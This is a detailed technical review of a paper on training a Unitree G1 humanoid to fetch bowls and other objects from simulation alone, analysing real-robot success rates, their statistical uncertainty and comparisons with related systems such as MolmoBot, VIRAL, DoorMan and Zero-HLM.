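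One safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the copied policy. Liu and colleagues trained image generators with and without such a penalty. Both reached 95% on the task, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and was 4.01 with it. Rayyan and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the bowl policy, and they report no measure comparable to image quality, such as collisions before and after reinforcement learning.

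## How well the policy worked on the real robot

Rayyan and colleagues ran the copied policy and the refined one on a physical G1. On the full task, the copied policy picked up the bowl in 17 of 30 trials and the refined policy in 22 of 30. That gain is almost the same as in simulation, but 30 trials per policy are too few to establish it on their own.

### The trials

Besides its 30 full-task trials, each policy had 22 grasp-only trials. None of the rooms appeared in training.

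Rayyan and colleagues show pictures of several quite different rooms but do not report how many rooms or bowls they used, how far the robot had to walk, or how high the tables were. These details matter because a bowl one meter away on an empty table is much easier to fetch than one four meters away behind a chair. They also do not report whether the two policies were tested from the same starting positions.

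The paper also does not define success for a real trial. Presumably the robot had to lift the bowl within a time limit, as in simulation. The paper does not report whether a trial still counted as a success if the robot bumped into furniture on the way, or how the researchers handled hardware failures.

The paper also doesn't break down the failures by type, so the refined policy's eight failed trials could have been missed grasps, dropped bowls, wrong stopping places or falls. The paper illustrates only one failure, in which the copied policy reached too early, and it's unclear whether that happened on the real robot or in the simulator.

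*MolmoB0T* reports its real trials in much more detail. It describes the four rooms and the objects in each, allows 900 control steps (one minute) per trial, and counts unsafe behavior such as a high-speed collision as a failure. It also gives the number of successes for every combination of object and container. It lists what went wrong in each of its nine door-opening trials, including several hardware faults.

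### Results and their uncertainty

Rayyan and colleagues give percentages and numbers of trials, from which the counts follow.

| Test | Copied policy | Refined policy | Gain in points | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, real | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Full task, simulated | 67 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| Grasp only, real | 16 of 22 (72.7%) | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 4.5 | 13.0 |
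| Grasp only, simulated | 75 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate $p$ for which

$$\left|\hat{p} - p\right| \le 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials. For 22 successes in 30 trials, it runs from about 56% to 86%. The refined policy might therefore fail almost half the time, or only about one time in seven. For the copied policy's 17 successes, the interval is 39% to 73%, so the two overlap a good deal.

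These intervals assume that the trials are independent, and trials in the same room may not be. If the robot has trouble with the lighting in one kitchen, it will probably have trouble there every time. With $m$ trials in each room and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same room, $n$ trials are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose, for example, that the 30 trials came from six rooms with five trials in each, and that $\rho$ was 0.3. They would be worth about 14 independent trials, and the interval would widen to roughly 47% to 90%. Without the number of rooms, nobody outside the project can work out the right figure.

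The gain from reinforcement learning is harder to measure than either success rate because both rates contribute error. The standard error of the real gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567 \times 0.433}{30} + \frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{30}} \approx 0.121$$

or about 12 points. A gain of 16.7 points is only 1.4 times that. If both policies had a true success rate of 65%, the refined one would still come out ahead by five or more successes about 11% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −7 to +40 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the researchers would have needed about 125 trials of each policy.

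The gain in simulation is more certain. It was 16 points with a standard error of 6, which gives a confidence interval of about 4 to 28 points. The main evidence that reinforcement learning helped therefore comes from the simulator, and the real trials provide some evidence that the benefit carried over to the robot.

The real-robot results also fit Rayyan and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning improved the full task much more than the grasp. The copied policy did 16 points worse on the full task than on the grasp alone, while the refined policy did only 4 points worse. The full-task gain was therefore 12 points larger than the grasp-only gain, but this difference comes from four small samples and has a standard error of 18 points. In simulation, the difference was also 12 points, with a standard error of about 8.5 points. The full-task gain in simulation is fairly well supported,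 but it isn't established that the grasp improved less.

### How closely simulation predicted the real results

Both policies had success rates about 10 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation for the full task, and about 2 points lower for the grasp-only test. The standard errors of these differences are between 9 and 10 points, so the real success rates could have been about the same as the simulated ones, or nearly 30 points lower on the full task.

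If the larger drop on the full task is real, the walk is a likely cause. The same commands may move the real G1 a little differently than the simulated one, so the robot would have to correct its position before reaching. The grasp-only test removes most of that difficulty.

The gap between the simulated and real scores could have other causes. Picking the best checkpoint probably inflated the simulated scores a little, and that inflation would not carry over to the robot. The real rooms may also have been harder or easier than the simulated ones, so a policy could transfer perfectly and still score lower if, for example, the real bowl was in a more awkward place.

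The two gains (16.7 and 16.0 points) agree so closely partly by luck. The standard error of the difference between them is about 13.5 points, so the real benefit could have been 50% smaller or larger without the trials revealing it.

*HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid loco-manipulation, used the same model of robot, the G1. It trained policies on simulated demonstrations of four tasks: picking up an apple, pushing a chair, putting a banana on a tray and moving a basket. The best policy's average success rate fell from 72.5% in simulation to 45.0% on the real robot. With 20 simulated and 10 real trials per task, that 27.5-point drop is about three times its standard error.

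FetchMan's drop of about 10 points is smaller than that, but the *HUMANO* policies learned each task from only 40 simulated demonstrations, and their robot had hands with several fingers instead of a simple gripper. The comparison shows that policies for the G1 still normally perform worse on the real robot than in simulation, but not which part of FetchMan's method kept its drop smaller.

### Replacing the encoder and the delta targets

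Rayyan and colleagues trained two altered versions of the copied policy to find out what made transfer possible. One used the image encoder SigLIP instead of DINOv3, and the other predicted absolute joint targets instead of deltas. They did not apply reinforcement learning to either.

| Copied policy | Full task, simulated | Full task, real | Grasp only, simulated | Grasp only, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
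| DINOv3 and deltas | 67 of 100 | 17 of 30 | 75 of 100 | 16 of 22 |
| SigLIP | 42 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 58 of 100 | 1 of 12 |
| Absolute targets | 45 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 62 of 100 | 2 of 12 |

Ten failures in ten trials do not mean that the true success rate is zero. The usual standard error formula gives zero here, which is misleading, so it is better to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before ten straight failures became very unlikely:

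$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.31$$

A policy that succeeds 31% of the time would fail all ten trials in about one set of ten out of 40. Either altered policy might therefore succeed up to about 30% of the time, and the tests are not enough to tell which of the two is worse.

Even so, ten trials are enough to show a large drop. A policy with the original copy's 56.7% success rate on the real robot would fail all ten trials only about 0.02% of the time. The altered policies also did worse on the robot than their simulated scores would suggest. If the SigLIP version had succeeded on the robot as often as in simulation, the probability of ten straight failures would have been about 0.4%. If its success rate had dropped 10 points from simulation to the robot, as the original's did, the probability would still have been only 2%.

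Simulated scores separated the better policies from the worse ones, but they did not show that the worse ones would fail every time on the real robot. Across the four policies that Rayyan and colleagues tested on the full task, the correlation between simulated and real success is 0.98, similar to the 0.96 that Kim and colleagues found for robot arms. Yet two policies that succeeded more than 40% of the time in simulation never succeeded on the robot.

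#### Why SigLIP may have failed

Rayyan and colleagues attribute the difference between the encoders to DINOv3's stronger geometric features. This is plausible because SigLIP learned by matching images with text, and a caption such as "a white bowl on a table" is correct wherever the bowl stands. An encoder can do well at that task without encoding the rim's position to the centimeter. SigLIP's lower scores in simulation also suggest that its output was less useful for this policy even before the switch to real images.

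However, a policy that uses SigLIP can still transfer to a real robot. The main policy in *MolmoB0T* used a frozen SigLIP encoder inside a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, and it succeeded in 95 of 120 real trials with an arm on a fixed base. The larger model may recover geometric information that FetchMan's smaller network could not extract from SigLIP's tokens.

Size is probably not the whole explanation, because *MolmoB0T* also tested a small policy that worked some of the time. This policy took its image tokens from a frozen SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP. In real kitchen trials, where the arm had to pick up an object and place it in a bowl, the policy succeeded 11 times out of 30, far below the large model's result.

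Training may also have mattered. *MolmoB0T* changed the colors of its simulated images during training, blurred or sharpened them, and turned some gray. Rayyan and colleagues describe no such step. Their domain randomization changes the simulated room and cameras, but every image comes from the same kind of renderer. DINOv3 may tolerate the remaining difference from real photographs better than SigLIP does. Training the SigLIP version on altered images would test this.

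#### Why absolute targets may have failed

Rayyan and colleagues explain the delta targets less fully. They take the result on the real robot as confirmation that outputs close to zero help with transfer. Perhaps real images slightly disturb the policy's output, which would do more harm with absolute targets because a small error can make the arm jump.

*MolmoB0T* found the opposite for its fixed arm. The researchers trained the same policy with each kind of target for 200,000 steps. The two versions did about equally well in simulation, but the one with absolute targets did much better on the real arm.

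Training time may explain part of the conflict between the two results. Rayyan and colleagues trained their absolute version for the same number of steps as the delta version, and it was already 22 points behind in simulation. Absolute targets may take longer to learn, in which case FetchMan's test compared a fully trained policy with a partly trained one. The robots also differ. A given set of joint angles always puts a fixed arm's hand in the same place in the room, but the position of a G1's hand also depends on where the robot stopped and how its body is leaning, so the policy has to keep adjusting the arm to compensate.

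The wheeled robot in *MolmoB0T* also used delta targets for its arms and torso, as did the simulated teacher in VIRAL, the humanoid system described in *Visual Sim-to-Real at Scale for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*. That makes them a sensible default for a robot that moves around. Rayyan and colleagues showed that this particular policy, trained in this way, did not work without DINOv3 or without delta targets, but they go too far in calling each necessary for zero-shot transfer.

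### What a 73% success rate means in practice

FetchMan's 22 of 30 (73%) is respectable as a research result. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trained G1 policies only on simulated data and averaged 66.7% on three tasks with more steps than FetchMan's. Its method starts by building a virtual copy of the scene from smartphone pictures, which FetchMan does not need.

In a home, the robot would fail to fetch the bowl about one time in four. Failures accumulate quickly when a job takes several fetches. If each fetch succeeds independently with a probability of 73.3%, the chance of fetching five bowls without a failure is

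$$0.733^{5} \approx 0.21$$

In a workplace that needed 50 fetches a day, the robot would fail about 13 times. For many jobs, dealing with those failures would take more effort than carrying the bowls by hand.

If each attempt had the same independent 73.3% chance of success, retrying would raise the success rate to 93% with two attempts and 98% with three. But some failures would probably repeat. If the robot can't recognize a glass bowl against a bright window, it will fail again from the same place. A failed grasp can also push the bowl out of reach or off the table. And the 73.3% may already include second tries, because nothing in the policy stops the robot from reaching again before time runs out.

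To use retries well, the robot would also need to detect that it had failed and choose what to do next. FetchMan's policy only outputs movement commands and keeps no memory of earlier attempts, but another program could handle this. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected a G1 to a general-purpose vision-language model that chooses among ready-made skills such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. When a skill fails, the model receives the outcome and can change its next step. The robot tidied a kitchen it had not been in before. A policy like FetchMan's could serve as one of the skills, and a failed grasp would then delay the task instead of ending it.

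How the robot fails matters as much as how often. Stopping short of the bowl and waiting causes little trouble, but knocking a full bowl onto the floor or falling against a person could do real harm. Anyone deciding whether to use the robot near children, for example, would need to know how often it hit something, how hard, and how it behaved when a person walked in front of it.

Thirty trials would have been too few to show that the robot was ready for everyday use even if all of them had succeeded, because a policy that fails almost 10% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, in places as varied as those where people would use it.

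## From bowls to many kinds of object

FetchMan's many-object policy, which takes the target's name as text, succeeded in 62% of simulated attempts, compared with 83% for the bowl policy.

### New scenes, new objects and new tasks

A robot policy can generalize in three ways. It can fetch a familiar kind of object in a room that was not in its training data. It can fetch an unfamiliar object, either a new example of a type it trained on, such as a new mug, or a type it never trained on. Or it can do something new with an object, such as put it in a drawer.

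FetchMan's evidence is best for new scenes, since every benchmark start and every real trial took place in one.

There is much less evidence on new objects. The bowls in the training data were 3D models, so the real bowls were presumably new to the policy, but they were the same kind of object. Rayyan and colleagues do not report whether the simulated test of the many-object policy used objects from the training data, so the 62% result may be for familiar objects in new rooms. There is no evidence on new tasks, because both policies only walk to an object and pick it up.

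It's also unclear how much it helps to vary the training objects. *MolmoB0T* varied the number of object types used to train a robot arm while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000. More types raised success in simulation but not on the real arm, possibly because the real test used only a few common objects.

### Training one policy for many objects

Rayyan and colleagues used the same program and scripted controller to generate 350,000 new demonstrations, with targets from all the categories that a robot can pick up. That is more than twice the 150,000 demonstrations used to train the bowl policy, but there are far fewer for each type of object. Kim and colleagues count almost 2,800 types among the Objaverse models in their scene library. If half of those types were suitable targets and the demonstrations were spread evenly, each type would appear about 250 times.

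The bowl policy needs no label because its target is always a bowl. With a mug, a book and a banana on the same table, the correct movement depends on which object is the target, so the policy needs the target's name as well as the images.

To add the name, Rayyan and colleagues replaced the DINOv3 image encoder with dino.txt, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Earlier training had aligned the two, so that the numbers for a word resemble the numbers for pictures of the thing it names. A common measure of this resemblance is

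$$\text{sim}(p_i, t) = \frac{p_i \cdot t}{\lVert p_i \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

where $p_i$ is the token for one square of the image and $t$ is the token for the name. The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the word "mug", squares that show the mug should score higher than squares that show the banana, even before the robot has any training.

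FetchMan's policy does not have to calculate this score explicitly. A cross-attention step mixes the name token into every image token, and the results replace the original image tokens as input to the transformer that generates commands. In standard cross-attention, a single text token always has a weight of 1, so every square would receive the same addition. Later layers would then make the selection, since they can compare the name with what each square shows. Training encourages this because the hand in the demonstrations always goes to the named object.

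The dino.txt encoders stay frozen, so training cannot correct them if they represent two kinds of object too similarly. Distance also makes the match harder. If the head camera covered 120 degrees evenly across its 384 pixels, a mug 8 cm wide and two meters away would be about 7 pixels wide, less than half the width of one of DINOv3's squares. A 15 cm bowl at the same distance would be about 14 pixels wide.

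A name can also be ambiguous, as "mug" is when there are two mugs on the table. Rayyan and colleagues do not explain how they handled such scenes. The program in *MolmoB0T* compared possible descriptions with all the other objects in the scene and rejected those that fitted another object almost as well. It could use "the ceramic mug" where "the mug" was not enough.

### Results of the many-object policy

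The policy's simulated score rose from about 40% after copying to about 62% after reinforcement learning. If each score comes from 100 starts, the gain has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Each update used 512 attempts in 64 groups, and the penalty for drifting from the copied policy had a weight of 0.01. Rayyan and colleagues do not explain why they added the penalty, but it makes sense with many objects, because each update covers at most 64 targets. Without the penalty, a change that improves the policy's grasps of those targets could worsen its grasps of other objects.

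It is unclear whether the gain extends to objects outside the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had a policy practice many tasks at once in the same scene library that FetchMan uses. Success also rose on tasks the policy had not practiced, including some with new types of object, and the improvement grew with the number and variety of practice tasks. Methods that trained a second network to score actions generalized much better than one that only copied the policy's successful attempts. FetchMan's method learns from failures but has no network that scores actions, so it fits neither description. The result is encouraging for FetchMan, but testing FetchMan's own policy on types of object left out of its training would give better evidence.

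Rayyan and colleagues ran only qualitative trials of the many-object policy on the real G1. It fetched objects from several categories but was "noticeably less robust" than the bowl policy. They give no counts, so its success rate on the real robot is unknown.

### MolmoBot

Rayyan and colleagues compare their many-object policy with MolmoBot, the main policy in *MolmoB0T*. MolmoBot learned entirely by copying 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, totaling about 5,700 hours. The demonstrations cover more than 94,000 environments and 11,000 objects, and took about 4,500 GPU-hours to generate. They include two robots: a Franka FR3 arm on a fixed base, and the Rainbow RB-Y1, which has wheels and two arms. Each robot has its own separately trained version of the policy.

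MolmoBot's vision-language model, Molmo2, receives a written instruction, the current camera images and images from about half a second earlier. A flow-matching network takes input from every layer of the model and generates 16 commands. The robot carries out eight of them, as in FetchMan.

In the real tests, the arm had to put a named object in or on another, such as a banana in a bowl. There were 40 such tasks in four rooms, with three trials of each. The researchers compared MolmoBot with $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. They also tested the older $\pi_0$ and a copy of its network, MolmoBot-Pi0, that they had trained only on simulated data. The project page for *MolmoB0T* gives the result for each task, which add up as follows:

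| Room | MolmoBot | MolmoBot-Pi0 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Kitchen | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Office | 21 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Total | 79.2% | 46.7% | 39.2% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot's lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ is far too large to be chance, but 42 of its 48 additional successes came from the workroom and the bedroom. The two policies were fairly close in the kitchen and the office, so the overall gap could be quite different in other rooms.

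The comparison between MolmoBot-Pi0 and $\pi_0$ is more informative about simulated data because both use the same network. MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on simulated data, succeeded 56 times, while $\pi_0$, trained on real data, succeeded 11 times. This is good evidence that simulation alone can teach an arm to handle varied real objects.

MolmoBot did not always pick out the right object. In two kitchen tasks, the arm had to put a mug into a bowl with an apple, a banana and a computer mouse also on the table. MolmoBot failed all six trials, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in four. But in the cluttered bedroom tasks, MolmoBot succeeded in all six trials.

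The results for the wheeled robot were weaker. In simulation, one policy trained on several tasks picked up objects in 44.8% of attempts, opened drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures in 25.2%, and opened doors in 70.2%. A policy trained only on doors opened them in 77.7% of attempts in simulation. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interrupted several of the trials.

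### How much easier a bowl is

MolmoBot had practiced on thousands of objects but still did much better with bowls. In a footnote, Rayyan and colleagues report that it succeeded 100% of the time with bowls and 66.8% of the time with diverse objects. The second figure comes from a simulated picking test with the fixed arm.

Bowls suit a two-finger gripper because the gripper can grasp the rim from above at almost any point. A bottle may need a grasp from the side, and a pen gives the fingers very little to hold. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in other policies. $\pi_{0.5}$ tended to grasp from above and did better with mugs and bowls, while a policy that tended to grasp from the side did better with bottles and apples.

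Harder objects could explain most of FetchMan's drop in success from bowls to many kinds of object. MolmoBot's success rate with varied objects was about two-thirds of its rate with bowls. FetchMan's copied bowl policy succeeded 67% of the time, and two-thirds of that is about 45%. The copied many-object policy reached 40%, a difference within the error of a 100-start test. The comparison is rough because MolmoBot used one policy for both figures and FetchMan used two.

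The 73.3% real-world success rate of FetchMan's bowl policy is therefore a poor estimate of how well the robot would fetch household objects in general.

### Whether a larger vision-language model would help

Rayyan and colleagues interpret the comparison differently. Their many-object policy reached 40% from copying, while MolmoBot reached 66.8% the same way. They infer that switching to a large vision-language model could substantially improve their policy, because it would connect the name more reliably to the right object in the image. They also suggest training the image encoder along with the policy. They tried neither, because both need much more computing power than they had.

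Some results in *MolmoB0T* support them. On the wheeled robot, a small policy picked up objects in 10.5% of simulated attempts, compared with 44.8% for the large one. But the policies also differed in other ways, including how they represented commands and which tasks they trained on.

MolmoBot's fixed arm and FetchMan are only loosely comparable. The arm does not have to walk, keep its balance or decide where to stop. It also has an external camera with a steady view of the workspace, while FetchMan's cameras move with the robot. The fixed-arm data also included about 780,000 picking demonstrations, more than twice FetchMan's 350,000, and showed the arm trying again after a failed grasp.

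The wheeled robot is a closer match to FetchMan, and even with the large model it scored 44.8%, only slightly above FetchMan's 40%. It had only about 63,000 picking demonstrations, so more data might have raised its score. But its task was easier in one respect, since Ai2's project announcement, *MolmoBot* (2026), puts navigation outside the project's scope. MolmoBot's advantage over FetchMan may therefore come largely from the fixed base and the additional data.

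Even a large model needs suitable training. Ai2 reports that MolmoAct 2, another of its robot policies, averaged 20.6% on the MolmoBot simulation benchmark, compared with 10.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$. MolmoBot averaged 64.1% on its simulated tests, probably because it had trained on similar scenes and tasks. The best test for FetchMan would be to train both kinds of network on the same 350,000 humanoid demonstrations.

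### Tasks that FetchMan has not tried

Picking up an object is one of eight basic tasks in the benchmark Kim and colleagues built for their scene library. The others include placing objects, opening and closing drawers and cabinets, opening doors, and finding an object 4 to 20 meters away, possibly in another room. Rayyan and colleagues leave doors, drawers and longer tasks to future work, though other humanoid systems already handle some of these.

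Doors and drawers would need a new scripted controller that follows the path of the moving part. The robot also can't brace itself, which would be a problem when a drawer sticks.

The scene library already includes a language model that can combine basic tasks into longer sequences, such as opening a fridge and then taking something out. But if the wheeled MolmoBot's successes at opening and picking were independent, it would complete both only about 11% of the time. Each new phase in a scripted controller would also add another switch that the policy cannot observe directly.

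One possible remedy is to give the policy the name of the current phase. *Atomic Policy* (2026) did this with MolmoBot's fixed arm, using a vision-language model to plan the phases and check the results. The arm placed one object next to another in 48.5% of simulated attempts, compared with 43.5% for a version that had further training but no planner. With 200 attempts each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

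FetchMan cannot do two-handed work, a limitation that Rayyan and colleagues do not list. The policy neither senses nor commands the left arm, so the robot could not carry a laundry basket by both handles or hold a jar while unscrewing the lid. Adding the left arm and gripper would lengthen each command from 15 numbers to 23. The scripted controller would also need to coordinate two grasps, but each of its stored grasps is for a single gripper.

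## How other methods train humanoids to walk and handle objects

FetchMan's policy learns by copying a hand-written controller. Other projects start with a policy trained by reward, a few human demonstrations, a library of reusable skills or computer-generated motion. The source of the behavior largely determines how much human work each new task requires. Most of these systems run on the Unitree G1 and, like FetchMan, leave balance to a separate controller.

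### Learning by reward, then copying

In *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), the G1 walks to a table, sets down the object it is holding, picks up another, then turns around and does the same at a second table. The researchers first trained a teacher for this task by reinforcement learning in simulation. At each step, the teacher received 226 numbers and no images. The numbers included the exact positions of objects and tables, the forces on the fingertips and the current stage of the task.

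They divided the cycle into five stages: walking, moving the hand into position to place the object, placing it, grasping and lifting the next one, and turning. At any moment, only the reward for the current stage counts:

$$R(t) = w_k\,\rho_k(t)$$

Here $k$ is the current stage, $\rho_k(t)$ is the reward for that stage at time $t$, and $w_k$ is the stage's weight. One term rewards the robot for approaching the object it will grasp:

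$$e^{-4(d - 0.45)^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in meters. This term is 0.30 at a distance of one meter and rises to 1 at 45 cm, so the robot earns something for a good approach long before it touches anything. The complete list has 36 terms, most of them penalties for things like jerky movement or tilting the object. FetchMan's reward has one term, which checks whether the robot fetched the target.

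Even with this guidance, a teacher that began every attempt at the start of the task succeeded less than 10% of the time. Xue, Ben and colleagues therefore recorded 200 demonstrations by teleoperating the simulated robot. The teacher didn't copy the demonstrations, but began each training attempt at a random moment from one of them. The robot might therefore start with its hand near the object and practice lifting before it had learned to walk to the table. With these starting points, the teacher's success rate reached nearly 95%.

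The second step was to train a student to reproduce the teacher's commands from a camera image and 113 numbers about the robot's body and commands. The teacher controlled the robot in half of the parallel simulations, as in behavior cloning. In the other half, the student controlled it and the teacher supplied corrections, as in DAgger. A policy trained with behavior cloning alone matched the teacher's commands sooner, but it could not correct its own mistakes and did poorly on the real robot.

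On the real G1, the student completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (92%), at 20.2 seconds per cycle. A teleoperator with over 1,000 hours of practice on the G1 succeeded every time but took slightly longer, 21.4 seconds. One with about an hour of practice succeeded 73% of the time.

Training took a lot of computing power, with 16 graphics processors for the teacher and 64 for the student. With only one or two processors, the teacher never reached a high success rate. People also had to design the rewards and record the 200 demonstrations. Xue, Ben and colleagues write that a few days of good teleoperation can often beat months of simulation engineering for a specific task.

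Rayyan and colleagues object that VIRAL trained in a narrow range of environments. VIRAL's settings support this objection, since its simulated tables varied in height by less than 3 cm, while FetchMan's robot trained in whole simulated buildings with furniture. VIRAL's real robot coped with different tables, tablecloths and lighting, but Xue, Ben and colleagues give no success counts for those variations.

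#### What VIRAL implies about DAgger

Rayyan and colleagues decided against DAgger because the scripted controller's corrections would depend on a phase that the policy never receives. But VIRAL trained successfully with DAgger even though its teacher received the stage as an input and its student did not, so a hidden stage does not rule out DAgger.

Unlike FetchMan's policy, VIRAL's student received its own previous action and the current commands, such as the walking speed, as inputs. The commands help indicate the stage of the task, since a robot commanded to walk forward is probably still in the walking stage. Students that received a longer history did better than those that received only the current step.

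VIRAL's teacher is a trained network that can give a command in any situation. The simulator uses fixed criteria to determine the stage of the task, even when the student has gone off course. FetchMan's teacher is a controller that would need new code for recovering from the policy's mistakes before it could give commands in those situations.

Rayyan and colleagues' argument is thus a good reason to expect less from DAgger with their controller and memoryless policy, but it doesn't show that DAgger would fail. They could also have given the policy its last command, which would have added only 15 numbers to its input, though the policy might then have learned simply to repeat that command.

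#### DoorMan

DoorMan offers stronger support for FetchMan's approach. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how DoorMan trains a G1 humanoid to open doors and walk through them. Like FetchMan, it trains a teacher with stage-based rewards and then a student with DAgger. The teachers succeeded 80–90% of the time, but the students plateaued at 50–70%.

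They then let the students practice with GRPO, the method FetchMan's Flow-GRPO builds on. The reward depended mainly on whether the robot got through the door, with small penalties for abrupt movement. The success rate rose to between 80.8% and 85.8%, depending on the type of door. Xue, He and colleagues attribute the stall to information the students lacked. They report that practice taught the students habits the teacher had never shown, such as keeping the relevant part of the door in view.

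DoorMan's use of GRPO is a close precedent for FetchMan's second training stage, although Rayyan and colleagues do not mention it when they discuss DoorMan. It strengthens their case that reinforcement learning can recover much of what a student loses by copying a privileged teacher. It also suggests that adding memory and DAgger to FetchMan might not have been enough, because DoorMan's students had both and still stalled.

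DoorMan's teacher also shows how detailed rewards can backfire. Early in training, clumsy grasps of the handle caused collisions and strained the motors, which lowered the robot's reward, so it learned to avoid the handle. Xue, He and colleagues solved this by saving the simulator's state whenever a robot entered a new stage and starting some later attempts from those saved states. On real doors, the final policy succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for beginners.

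#### SUGARv2

In *SUGARv2*, Wu, Gui and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid designing a new reward for each task. For each task, they had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, write a template that specifies a sequence of key body poses, the hands' positions relative to the object, and when each hand should touch it. Other software adapts the template to each layout and fills in the motion between poses. The result is a complete planned movement of robot and object, called a reference, which takes about 0.4 minutes to generate.

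The teacher earns reward for following the reference, so the same kind of reward works for every task. The student first learns to imitate the teacher from images, then trains with both imitation and reward. With 100 references per task, the students averaged 91.0% on five simulated tasks and succeeded in 38 of 50 trials on a real G1. After a missed grasp, the robot sometimes continued the task empty-handed.

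Their tests also separate the effects of copying and reward:

| Training method, same references | Average success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Copying, then copying and reward together | 91.0% |
| Copying, then reward only | 70.6% |
| Copying only | 41.4% |
| VIRAL's learning method | 39.6% |
| Reward only | 0.0% |

FetchMan also did better when trained with reward after copying than with copying alone. The best result in the table came from continuing to copy during the reward stage, but FetchMan's bowl policy stopped copying when that stage began. Continuing might not help FetchMan as much, because the policy would keep copying the same badly timed handoff from its scripted controller.

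### Adapting a few human demonstrations

Zero-HLM starts with a person teleoperating the robot in a simulated copy of a real room. Yang and colleagues recorded 15 demonstrations for each of three tasks. In one, the robot walks to a table and moves a banana into a basket. In another, it squats to pick up a hat, stands and carries it to a cabinet. In the third, it carries a fruit basket with both hands, closes a cabinet door with its foot and puts the basket on a stool.

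The virtual room was built from smartphone pictures. One version uses Gaussian splatting, which fits many small colored blobs to the pictures to produce realistic images. An AI agent built a second version, with solid surfaces and moving doors, for simulating the physics. Building the scene and seven objects took a little over seven hours and cost about $23.

Zero-HLM's program then adapts the 45 recordings to new arrangements. A path planner supplies a new walk, and the hand's path moves with the object:

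$$H_{\text{new}}(t) = B_{\text{new}}\,B_{\text{rec}}^{-1}\,H_{\text{rec}}(t)$$

Here $H_{\text{rec}}(t)$ is the hand's pose (its position and orientation) at time $t$ in the recording, and $B_{\text{rec}}$ and $B_{\text{new}}$ are the object's poses in the recording and in the new arrangement. $H_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the pose the hand should now take. If the banana lies 10 cm farther left, with the same orientation, the whole hand path moves 10 cm left.

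The simulated robot rarely stops exactly where planned, so Yang and colleagues adjust the scene to match. If the robot stops 4 cm too far left, the program moves the relevant objects 4 cm left and runs the attempt again. This is legitimate for training data because a successful demonstration is useful wherever the table stands. In a test on the banana task, 61% of attempts succeeded with all corrections and only 16% without this adjustment.

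The program produced 4,800 successful demonstrations, on average 1.8 times as fast as people could collect them on the real robot. Yang and colleagues used the demonstrations to train GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action policy from NVIDIA, and tested it in 20 real-world trials per task.

| Training data per task | Banana | Hat | Fruit basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 46.7% |
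| 100 simulated | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 66.7% |

Training on 800 simulated demonstrations had a 20-point advantage over training on 100 real ones, with a standard error of about 9 points. With 100 demonstrations of either kind, the results were about the same. That is still a good result for simulation, because simulated demonstrations were much easier to produce in large numbers.

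Simulated data helped more when the robot or objects were in positions the real demonstrations had not covered. A policy trained on simulated demonstrations of those positions succeeded in 69 of 100 trials, compared with 23 for the policy trained on real data.

Realistic images seem to matter too. With 100 demonstrations of the banana task, the policy succeeded in 7 of 20 real trials after training on the splatted images and 3 of 20 after training on ordinary rendered ones. The samples are small, and most of the difference came from picking up the banana. Zero-HLM reproduces the appearance of one room, which suits a robot that will work there, but someone would have to photograph each new room. FetchMan uses ordinary rendering and relies on varied scenes instead.

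*DemoHLM* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) needs even less from people: one demonstration per task, recorded in simulation, from which it generates up to 5,000 variations. Its closest task to FetchMan's is walking to a cube, grasping it and lifting it. Success in simulation rose from 57% with 100 generated demonstrations to 78% with 1,000 and 88% with 5,000. FetchMan's policy was also still improving at 5,000, before its plateau, so the two results are consistent.

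DemoHLM's policy receives the object's position and orientation as numbers from a separate vision program, so it doesn't have to find the object in an image. The vision program needs a 3D model of the object, so the robot couldn't fetch somebody's bowl without a model of that bowl. The robot succeeded in 25 of 35 real trials across seven tasks, including three of five with the cube.

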